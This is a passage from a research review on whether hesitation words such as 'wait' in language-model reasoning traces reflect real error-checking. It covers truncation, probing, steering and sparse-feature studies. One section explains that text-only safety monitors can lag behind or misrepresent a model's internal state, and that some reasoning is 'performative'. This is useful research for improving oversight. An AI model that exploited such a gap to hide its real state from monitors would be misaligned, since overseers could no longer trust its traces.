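It is less clear that the added word has to express doubt, because the comparison contains no neutral opening such as "Next". Qian and colleagues tried a similar method with 15 words, including "So", "Therefore" and "First" as well as "Hmm" and "Wait". With a large enough token budget, DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B did better on three mathematics tests with these additions than without them. The researchers didn't report results for each word, so "Therefore" may have worked as well as "Wait" or contributed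 nothing.

Later tests of "Wait" have been less encouraging. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1's answers to some AIME problems alternated between right and wrong as the "Wait"s accumulated. It solved one problem with one "Wait" but not with two, and another with two but not with one. For most problems, the answer didn't change. Wu attributes most of s1's apparent improvement with longer reasoning to the other half of budget forcing, in which a low limit forces the model to answer before it is ready.

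Wu also tested four other models. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after one "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8% after one or two. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word in 55.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answers more often, and its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. However, Wu appended "Wait" to the finished output and sent the whole conversation back to the model. A model may be less likely to reconsider after stating a final answer than in the middle of its reasoning.

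The procedure has since become a standard way to lengthen reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses repeated "Wait"s to bring traces to an exact number of tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) appends up to four "Wait"s to the traces of a Qwen3.5-4B model trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens. The model generated more tokens but did not regain the usual benefit of longer reasoning.

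### Inserting doubt into failed attempts

Budget forcing adds "Wait" to both right and wrong solutions. Kim and colleagues used only failed attempts by the 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models, which rarely express doubt on their own. They cut each attempt after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and let the model continue, either with nothing added or after an inserted phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

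With a short phrase like this, the models recovered in around 15% of the failed attempts, even though the phrase didn't indicate where the mistake was. They recovered less often without a phrase, and almost never when the cut came at 90%. The exact wording made little difference, although phrases with "Wait" worked slightly better than phrases with "Hmm".

Letting the model continue without an added phrase is a useful control, because some attempts succeed on a second try by luck. But near the end of an attempt, a model with no added phrase will usually write out its wrong answer, while almost any phrase that reopens the question might lead to more work. A neutral phrase such as "Let's go through the steps" would help separate the effect of doubt from the effect of further work.

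The experiment also inserted doubt only where an attempt had failed. In ordinary use nobody knows which attempts have failed, and the same phrase could lead a model to abandon a correct answer. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro forced a small model to reconsider all its MATH-500 answers, it changed about one right answer to a wrong one for every two wrong answers it corrected.

According to the same paper, the expressions of doubt that models produce on their own are mostly unnecessary. Kim and colleagues sampled 80 responses from each of four reasoning models, all containing an expression of doubt that no visible error had prompted. GPT-5 judged that the reasoning had gone wrong by that point in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

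Whether this shows poor judgement depends on how common errors are. In the test with planted errors by Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of the correct passages. If a model with these rates made an error in one passage out of ten, it would write about 7 justified "wait"s and 23 unnecessary ones in 100 passages. Only 24% would be justified, although the word is almost three times as likely after an error. But if 24% of all passages contained errors, doubts that were right 24% of the time would be no better than random. We can't tell which description fits the four models without knowing how often their reasoning was wrong where they expressed no doubt.

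Even when inserting "wait" helps, the result shows only that the word can trigger a useful check. It leaves open whether the model normally writes "wait" because it has detected a problem or writes it at random.

### Whether unwritten doubt can affect later tokens

Kim and colleagues explain their results by arguing that doubt has no effect until the model puts it into words. In their view, each token depends on the text so far and not on internal states, so unexpressed uncertainty is "informationally inert".

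In a transformer, the activations at each token remain available, and attention reads them in every later pass. For example, if a middle layer computes at the word "boxes" that 144 is less than 150, the next layer up can use that result at the following token, whatever that token is. Brauer and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing only a model's activations over a row of dots, which changed its answers.

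The activations are fully determined by the text and so contain no information that the text lacks, as a defender might point out, but the same is true of the written word. The model derives both the doubt and the "Wait" from the same text, plus some randomness in the choice of token, so neither brings new evidence about the right answer. Writing can add serial computation, which helps most when a doubt forms late in the network, with few layers left to use it. "Wait" also makes a check more likely to follow. These are good reasons to think that expressing doubt helps, but they don't show that unexpressed doubt has no effect.

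The paper also offers a proof that occasional expressions of doubt are enough to resolve a model's uncertainty. Let *H*<sub>0</sub> be the initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and η the level we want to reach. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, and each expression reduces the uncertainty by at least δ, then the expected number of steps τ satisfies

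$$E[\tau] \le \frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

For example, going from 3 bits to 0.5 with ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 takes at most 2,500 tokens on average. The proof depends on the assumption that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty, which is close to what it was meant to support. It also assumes that no other token increases uncertainty. Models that repeat the same failed approach, writing "wait" each time, don't fit these assumptions. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer, in which case its uncertainty falls without any benefit.

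### Replacing whole sentences

Researchers can reduce the substitution problem by replacing the sentence that contains a marker with one that means something different. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* for all kinds of sentences in the traces of DeepSeek's distilled 14B model.

For each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model could write a different sentence, *T*. They then discarded the cases in which *T* was too similar in meaning to *S*. If the model replaced "Wait, that's too few" with "Hold on, that's not enough", for instance, the comparison should leave that continuation out. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

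$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the final answer when the trace keeps *S*, *A′* is the answer when *T* replaces it, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose 95% of continuations reach 13 boxes and 5% reach 12 when the trace includes "Wait, 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils", but 60% reach 13 and 40% reach 12 when a different sentence replaces it. The importance of the original sentence is then 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.05), or about 0.8 bits. A sentence that had no effect on the distribution of answers would score zero.

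Sentences in which the model planned or managed uncertainty (for example, by backtracking) scored higher on average than those in which it recalled facts or calculated. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the trace at each sentence and made the model answer, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a decision to try another method may not change the model's immediate answer but can determine which calculation comes next.

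They also found that some of the model's attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens the model uses, concentrate on the same few sentences throughout the trace. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on later sentences, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

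This is better evidence that hesitation matters than the results of banning a list of words, because the model wrote the sentences itself and a paraphrase should not hide their effect. But it concerns whole sentences, and "Wait, 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils" might be just as influential without its first word. The study also covers only 20 traces, from ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of direction is most likely to change the answer. The model is also distilled, and distilled models seem to depend most on their markers.

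## Whether the answer is still changing when the model says "wait"

If the answer was already fixed before the model wrote "wait", the "wait" can't have produced it. Researchers have tried to find out when the answer stops changing, either by making the model answer early or by looking for the answer in its activations.

### Reading an answer before the model gives it

In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts off the trace, adds the token that ends the reasoning, and then adds the start of an answer, such as "The final answer is", for the model to complete. Doing this after every sentence produces a series of answers. In the pencil example, the model would probably answer 12 if stopped after "so 12 boxes" and 13 if stopped one sentence later.

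Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3 models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, however, the models switched to another answer for up to three sentences and then back about three times per trace. A change of answer next to a single "wait" may therefore be noise. Datta and colleagues also analysed a smoothed series that counts a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences.

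A forced answer also doesn't quite show what the model "thinks" at that moment, because the added words push it to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that such measurements depend on how the experimenter words the possible answers. An experimenter who records only the most probable answer will also miss a fall in its probability from 90% to 60%.

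An answer probe predicts a model's final answer from its activations, without interrupting the model. The experimenter trains the probe on many finished traces, then applies it to unfinished ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe reading one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time on questions with four options. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily and combines their activations, was right 88.0% of the time. The answer seems to be readable at some tokens and not at others.

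A probe may find information that the model isn't using, or compute part of the answer itself. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. This doesn't rule out either problem, because a probe trained on random labels would perform at chance with or without them. The similar results from truncation tests on the same large models are more reassuring.

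### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues applied both methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the model's answer from only the text of each unfinished trace, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the probe and the truncation test identified the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before the text monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. For R1, the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the monitor's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap shrank less for GPT-OSS, from 0.435 to 0.227, so the probe could still detect its answers somewhat earlier than the monitor could on the hard questions.

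Two of R1's traces show the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted an answer with over 90% confidence from the beginning. On a question about Python, the probe had reached 90% confidence in one option when R1 wrote, at step 38, that the question was about Python 3, not Python 2. The text and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

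Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label paragraphs in which the model reconsidered, realized something or backtracked. They listed "Wait" and "Actually" as signs of backtracking and "Hmm" and "But wait" as signs of reconsidering, but told Gemini to label only genuine changes of course. The labels therefore count changes of course rather than the hesitation markers that often signal them.

They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU, these were 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table gives the number of labelled events per paragraph.

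| Event | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

These events were about twice as frequent in the less confident traces as in those where the probe's confidence never dropped below 90% (2.25 times for R1 and 1.8 times for GPT-OSS). That is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that its confident traces contained about 28% of all paragraphs and 15% of the events.

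The other group can include traces without large shifts, such as one in which confidence stays at 85% throughout. The two groups also contain different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

The timing of hesitations would be better evidence. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer from one paragraph to the next, and asked whether the model was more likely to reconsider in the next ten paragraphs. R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift on MMLU, but showed no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS reconsidered in 59% of the windows after a shift on MMLU and in 35% of the others, but on GPQA-Diamond it reconsidered less often after a shift. The results for the opposite order, a hesitation followed by a shift, were no more consistent, and all the results depended heavily on the chosen window and size of shift.

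The method may be too coarse to find a pattern. GPT-OSS reconsidered 0.064 times per paragraph, so about half of all ten-paragraph windows would contain a reconsideration by chance. The probes were also trained only on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond their average accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Some of the shifts there may be probe errors rather than changes in the model.

### The commitment boundary

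Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions, truncating each trace after every sentence. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model, when stopped after sentence *i*, begins its answer with the first token of its eventual answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability the most:

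$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability without any reasoning. In the pencil example, suppose the probability of answering 13 is 0.05 before any reasoning, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.98 after sentences one to five. The boundary is the fourth sentence, "Wait, 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils", which raises the probability by 0.75.

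Every trace has a boundary by this definition, because one rise has to be the largest. But in gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. Confidence then stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values in every trace the study analysed.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma, depending on the task, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reached the opposite conclusion from nine models and seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens to estimate whether a model had internally settled on the correct answer at each step, and checked whether that matched the answer having appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average, and agreement varied more between tasks than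 between models. Because the two studies measured different things on different traces, it is still uncertain whether the model or the task matters more.

Scalena and colleagues also counted the sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three. "Wait" and "but" were common both before and after the boundary. Qwen3-14B, for example, began about 12% of its sentences with "but" on either side. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the three models, but no marker shifted consistently in all three. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from a "wait" about whether the answer is still changing.

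This result applies only to selected traces, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and kept only traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Many of R1's confident MMLU traces would have failed the first condition, so the two studies appear to conflict partly because they looked at different kinds of traces. The second condition removes failed attempts, in which hesitation tends to be more common and may be distributed differently.

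They also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. Some models split numbers into digits. For those models, "12" and "13" both begin with "1", so the pencil trace would have been discarded. Such collisions affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

### Whether the text after the boundary matters

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction and then forcing an answer. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

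| Numbers corrupted | Corruption up to the boundary | Corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions were unequal. When the researchers corrupted the later part, the model still had the intact derivation up to the boundary, but when they corrupted the earlier part, they also deleted everything after it, which left the model no clean copy of the derivation. The boundary sentence may also state the answer, in which case corrupting it can overwrite the answer directly. Keeping the later text would have made the comparison fairer, although the model could then have copied the answer from it.

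A survival rate of 72% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the steps after the boundary have "no causal influence". Without corruption the answer would have survived every time, so errors placed only in those steps changed it in 28% of runs. The model evidently reads these steps, but it may not need them to reach its answer. False numbers can do harm even where the true ones did not help, for example if the model copies a corrupted restatement of its answer.

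Li and colleagues found a smaller effect. They classed 58.0% of the mismatches in their study as steps where the model had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. They also report that the answer never changed during these steps, but this is almost guaranteed, because they chose steps where the model's confidence barely moved.

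A similar problem affects the commitment boundary. If a check finds a mistake and changes the answer, the probability of the eventual answer jumps at that point, so the boundary will usually fall at the check or later. The checks after the boundary are the ones that found nothing to change, so judging checks only by these cases would understate how often they correct mistakes.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) made Qwen3.5-9B answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and located, in hindsight, the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. But stopping the model as soon as three consecutive forced answers agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 and 2.4 points, because the model, if allowed to continue, often revised an answer that had stayed the same for thousands of tokens.

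Much of the extra text can still be cut. Lorup retrained the model mainly on its own shortest correct solutions, and the new version used a third fewer tokens on 8,983 problems with almost no loss of accuracy. The savings came mostly from the reasoning after the answer had stopped changing. However, when both versions could continue to 80,000 tokens, the retrained one solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hardest problems. Lorup didn't count hesitation markers, but the result suggests that a model can't drop all its late checks without losing some accuracy.

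### "Decorative" checks

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score every step separately. They change the numbers in a step slightly and measure how far this moves the probability of the model's final answer when it must answer immediately afterwards. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which gives a difference *a*, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, which gives *b*. The "True-Thinking Score" of step *s* is the average size of the two effects:

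$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a| + |b|\right)$$

Suppose changing the numbers in the pencil example's "Wait" sentence lowers the probability of 13 from 0.90 to 0.70 when the earlier sentences are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.50 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15. It includes the second measurement because a correct check may look useless when the earlier work already supports the same answer.

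Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. By this definition, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters. In one trace, a model calculated that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the calculation with more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

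Hesitation is not especially decorative by this measure, since most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations. The measure also puts hesitation at a disadvantage because it records only the immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans and doubts mattered more than calculations only when the model could keep reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues have more worrying evidence about cases where the earlier work is wrong, which is when a check is most valuable. They collected cases in which they had corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model followed the errors anyway. When they added a steering vector to the activations at the check's tokens, the model reached the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. A model can therefore write out a correct check and fail to use it. Because the researchers selected cases where the model had failed,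 the 51% doesn't measure how common such failures are.

### Rechecking answers that are probably right

Apart from whether the model has settled on an answer, its activations may or may not indicate whether that answer is correct. If they do, the model could use that information to stop or to say "wait".

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the traces of six open models at paragraphs containing words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". They merged the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each piece to predict whether that answer was correct. Most pieces therefore end just before the model starts to reconsider.

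The probes ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than 70% of the time in most tests, and more than 90% of the time for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on AIME problems. Their predicted probabilities were also mostly close to the actual rates of correct answers. The probes did less well on subjects they weren't trained on. For an 8B Llama model, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked pairs of answers to MATH problems correctly 74% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe trained on MATH.

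Part of this success may come from recognizing easy problems, on which most answers are right. But difficulty should be detectable early, and the accuracy of the probe for the Llama model rose as the answer approached, from about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece to 79% at the end. The probe therefore probably also picked up something about the particular answer.

The models didn't fully use this information. Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct. This cut its token use on MATH by 24%, while its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model's MATH traces had more than six pieces per problem, and about 77% of their intermediate answers were correct, so most of its rechecking began after it had already found the right answer.

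This counts against the idea that a model writes "wait" only when it has detected an error, but it is compatible with the weaker link that Kou and colleagues found when they planted errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a low probe score made reconsideration more likely.

### Informative about a question, unreliable at a step

The number of hesitations in a whole trace can help show whether the model was confident throughout, even if a single hesitation does not. At the rates Boppana and colleagues found, a 60-paragraph R1 trace would contain 1.2 changes of course on average if the model was confident throughout and 2.7 if it was not. If these fell at random, about 3% of the confident traces and 29% of the others would contain four or more. If both kinds of trace were equally common, a reader who saw four or more could be fairly sure that the model had not been confident throughout.

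Suppose a trace has 100 sentences and the answer settles at sentence 20, as it might in Gemma. If one sentence in ten opens with "wait" both before and after that point, two "wait"s will come before it and eight after. A reader who guesses at each "wait" that the answer is still open will be right 20% of the time, no better than guessing the same at random sentences. The model might still write "wait" more often on questions that are hard for it, so both results can hold for the same model.

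This matters for safety monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a trace to see what a model is about to do and why. Boppana and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads only the text may lag behind the model's internal state or misrepresent it. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation try to be truthful and relevant, and to say as much as is needed and no more. Training that rewards correct answers does something to encourage relevant and accurate traces, but little to encourage brief ones or ones that show when the answer is already settled.

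The lag Boppana and colleagues measured probably overstates the problem somewhat, because they told their monitor to reply "N/A" whenever it was unsure. But a better text monitor would still face traces like the one about the "New World Order", where R1 wrote as though the question were open. The researchers therefore suggest that monitors also use probes on the activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

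## What happens inside the model just before "wait"

Researchers have also examined the activations that lead to "wait". If they found only a component that makes the word more likely regardless of how well the work is going, that would favour the habit hypothesis. If they found a state that forms before the word, varies with how well the work is going, and changes the reasoning that follows, that would favour the computation hypothesis.

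### Steering towards backtracking

To find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a behaviour, researchers average the activations where the behaviour occurs and subtract the average over all the text:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} a_j$$

Here *a* stands for the activations in one sample, *D*<sub>+</sub> for the samples that show the behaviour, *D* for all samples and *v* for the resulting steering vector. Some studies subtract the average of a contrasting set instead of the average over *D*. To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of *v* to its activations as it generates text.

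For example, suppose a toy model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when it backtracks and (1, 1) overall. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding 1.5 times this vector to the activations (1, 2) gives (4, 2), and later layers continue from the altered values.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed vectors for backtracking, expressed uncertainty and other behaviours in three of DeepSeek's distilled models. They used passages that GPT-4o had labelled in the models' traces for 500 tasks. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in moderately similar directions.

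GPT-4o mislabelled some passages. The averages also included tokens from the labelled passages, which is a bigger problem for identifying what precedes "wait". Backtracking often begins with "Wait", so the vector may partly encode that the model has just written the word.

### A signal from the sentence before

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took their averages from earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, the most effective vector came from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

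In the pencil example, that would be around "150 ÷ 12", before the model had rounded the result down to 12 boxes. In a case like this, the signal can't mean that the model has detected a mistake, because it hasn't made one yet. The signal could reflect something more general, such as difficulty. Ward, Lin and colleagues report in a summary on the Alignment Forum that they tested whether the vector represents uncertainty and got inconclusive results.

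They also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek used to make the distilled reasoning model, and computed a second vector from its activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore seems to represent something useful already, and fine-tuning seems to have taught the reasoning model to respond to it by backtracking.

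The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. This is high, but both vectors came from the same text, and one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The difference in how the two models respond to the vectors is more informative.

Ward and colleagues checked whether their steering vectors work simply by raising the probability of "wait". They used the logit lens to see which tokens each vector favoured. The base model's vector from layer 10, where steering worked best, did not favour "wait" or "but". The reasoning model's vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. So the layer-10 vector probably represents an earlier state that later layers turn into backtracking.

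The study covers only one reasoning model, and it measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths tested. It had labelled some genuine backtracking as uncertainty, and the researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83%. Still, some of the extra "wait"s may not have marked actual backtracking.

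The direction was also present at a large share of tokens, including many where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals that act together.

They compared the vector with several controls, including random noise and vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. Their vector had by far the largest effect, but noise also produced more "wait"s while the text stayed coherent. The noise may have disrupted the model's computation, making "wait" a justified response. Or "wait" may simply be a word the model defaults to when its activations are disturbed. The same two explanations could apply to the effect of quantization on hesitation words.

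### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

To compute a steering vector, researchers must first choose a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions chosen out of many thousands:

$$a \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, v_k$$

Each direction *v*<sub>k</sub> is called a feature, *f*<sub>k</sub> is its strength at a given token, and *b* is a constant. Most features have a strength of zero at any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

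Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a variant called a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models together. They trained it on the same Llama pair as Ward and colleagues and obtained 32,768 features. To find the ones that affect "wait", they cut traces just before the first "wait" and scored each feature by how much its removal would change the word's probability:

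$$m_k = M(x) - M(x \mid f_k = 0)$$

*M*(*x*) is the total probability of "wait" in all its spellings after the text *x*. If that probability is 0.30 and removing a feature lowers it to 0.22, the feature scores 0.08. Rerunning the model for every feature would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the scores from how sensitive *M* is to small changes in the activations. They averaged each feature's scores over 620 traces and kept the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

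They then steered the model with each of these 100 features on one problem, which was to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. Many of the features that favour "wait" soon produced strings like "WaitWait", and subtracting them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features contribute directly to the word, and it is unclear whether they do anything else. These features fit the habit hypothesis best, although a feature with a subtler role at its normal strength might also produce nonsense when amplified this much.

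Other features changed what the model did. One made it return to its original approach, and another made it recall supposed facts, including something called "Goldlerian Numbers". A third made it conclude when added and try again when subtracted. Most of the distinctive changes came from features that make "wait" *less* likely, so the activations before the word seem to help determine which of several ways the model continues. But some effects look more like exaggerated style than better reasoning, such as when one feature made the model keep repeating that it didn't know.

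Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, steering only the first 100 tokens. The model had originally solved 81 of the problems.

| Feature | Normal effect on "wait" | Accuracy with steering (%) | Median increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers its probability | 84 | 28% |
| 744 | Lowers its probability | 81 | 39% |
| 25929 | Lowers its probability | 79 | 21% |
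| 31748 | Raises its probability | 61 | 45% |

Differences of two or three problems could easily be due to random sampling, but the loss of 20 probably wasn't. Steering with features can lengthen the reasoning without improving it. Without a comparison with random directions of the same strength, we can't tell whether feature 31748 disrupted the reasoning in some specific way or just damaged the model's output.

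### Features that only detect words

A feature that is active during reasoning may be responding only to words that are common in reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why sparse methods tend to find such features. Training penalizes an autoencoder for how strongly its features activate, which favours a single strong cue over a pattern spread across many directions.

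Suppose reasoning adds 5 to a direction for "wait" and 0.5 to each of 100 other directions, which together represent the reasoning. The two parts are equally large, since √(100 × 0.5²) = 5. If the penalty reduces every strength by 1, with a minimum of 0, the "wait" direction drops to 4 and the other 100 drop to 0.

Ma and colleagues selected the features that best distinguished reasoning traces from ordinary web text in several models. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45–90% of the features became noticeably more active. For 248 of the remaining features, they used Gemini 3 Pro to search for non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

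This test was very strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. A model's reasoning may also be spread over many features, none of which would pass on its own. Troitskii and colleagues chose features by their effect on the next word, not by where they were active, so this result doesn't refute theirs. It does show that giving a feature a name such as "backtracking" requires more evidence than a list of passages containing "Wait".

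### Tracing one "Wait" back through the network

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the habit hypothesis. Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. Hu and colleagues replaced the MLPs in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B with those of the base model, then trained sparse features to reproduce the changes made by fine-tuning. They could then trace which of these features and earlier tokens contributed to a prediction.

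In one trace, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to an AIME problem was 70, yet its most likely next token was "Wait". The largest contributions to this prediction came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended mainly on the base model's own processing and on features that are active at formatting tokens in the prompt. Earlier "wait"s in the trace also contributed. The answer "70" did not contribute meaningfully, and none of the features from fine-tuning seemed to check the work or express uncertainty. Hu and colleagues conclude that what the model learned in fine-tuning triggers hesitation "reflexively".

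They then collected all 5,623 features of these two kinds, out of about 229,000. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Suppressing the selected features in the original distilled model, without the replacement parts, also shortened its responses but reduced accuracy somewhat more.

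However, the answer in the traced example was correct, so there was no mistake for the model to detect. Hu and colleagues saw similar patterns elsewhere, including in a case where the model found a typo in the prompt. The method also shows only what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may already check its work. If so, fine-tuning might only have connected that check to the word "wait". This would fit Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model contains a useful signal but doesn't use it.

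### A general sense of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal of success or failure without using examples of backtracking. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took a paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule and compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied it. The difference, which they call the value axis, should represent being on the right track.

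They then measured how closely the model's activations matched this direction while it solved AIME problems. The match fell sharply just before phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". Steering the model towards low value made it backtrack in more of its attempts, and steering it towards high value had the opposite effect. The direction also distinguished correct code from corrupted code.

The computation hypothesis predicts a signal like this one, which comes before the word, applies to unrelated tasks and affects what the model does. But the model may already have written that something is wrong just before "Wait", for example that a length has come out negative. The activations might then reflect that remark rather than an unspoken check. The study also mainly covers one small model, and the axis may include features specific to the guessing game.

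In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues tested a similar idea on three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence vector from the difference between high and low ratings, and a commitment vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

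The table shows the effect of subtracting or adding each vector at a single token. "Hesitation" is the probability that the next word is "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar, and its changes are in percentage points.

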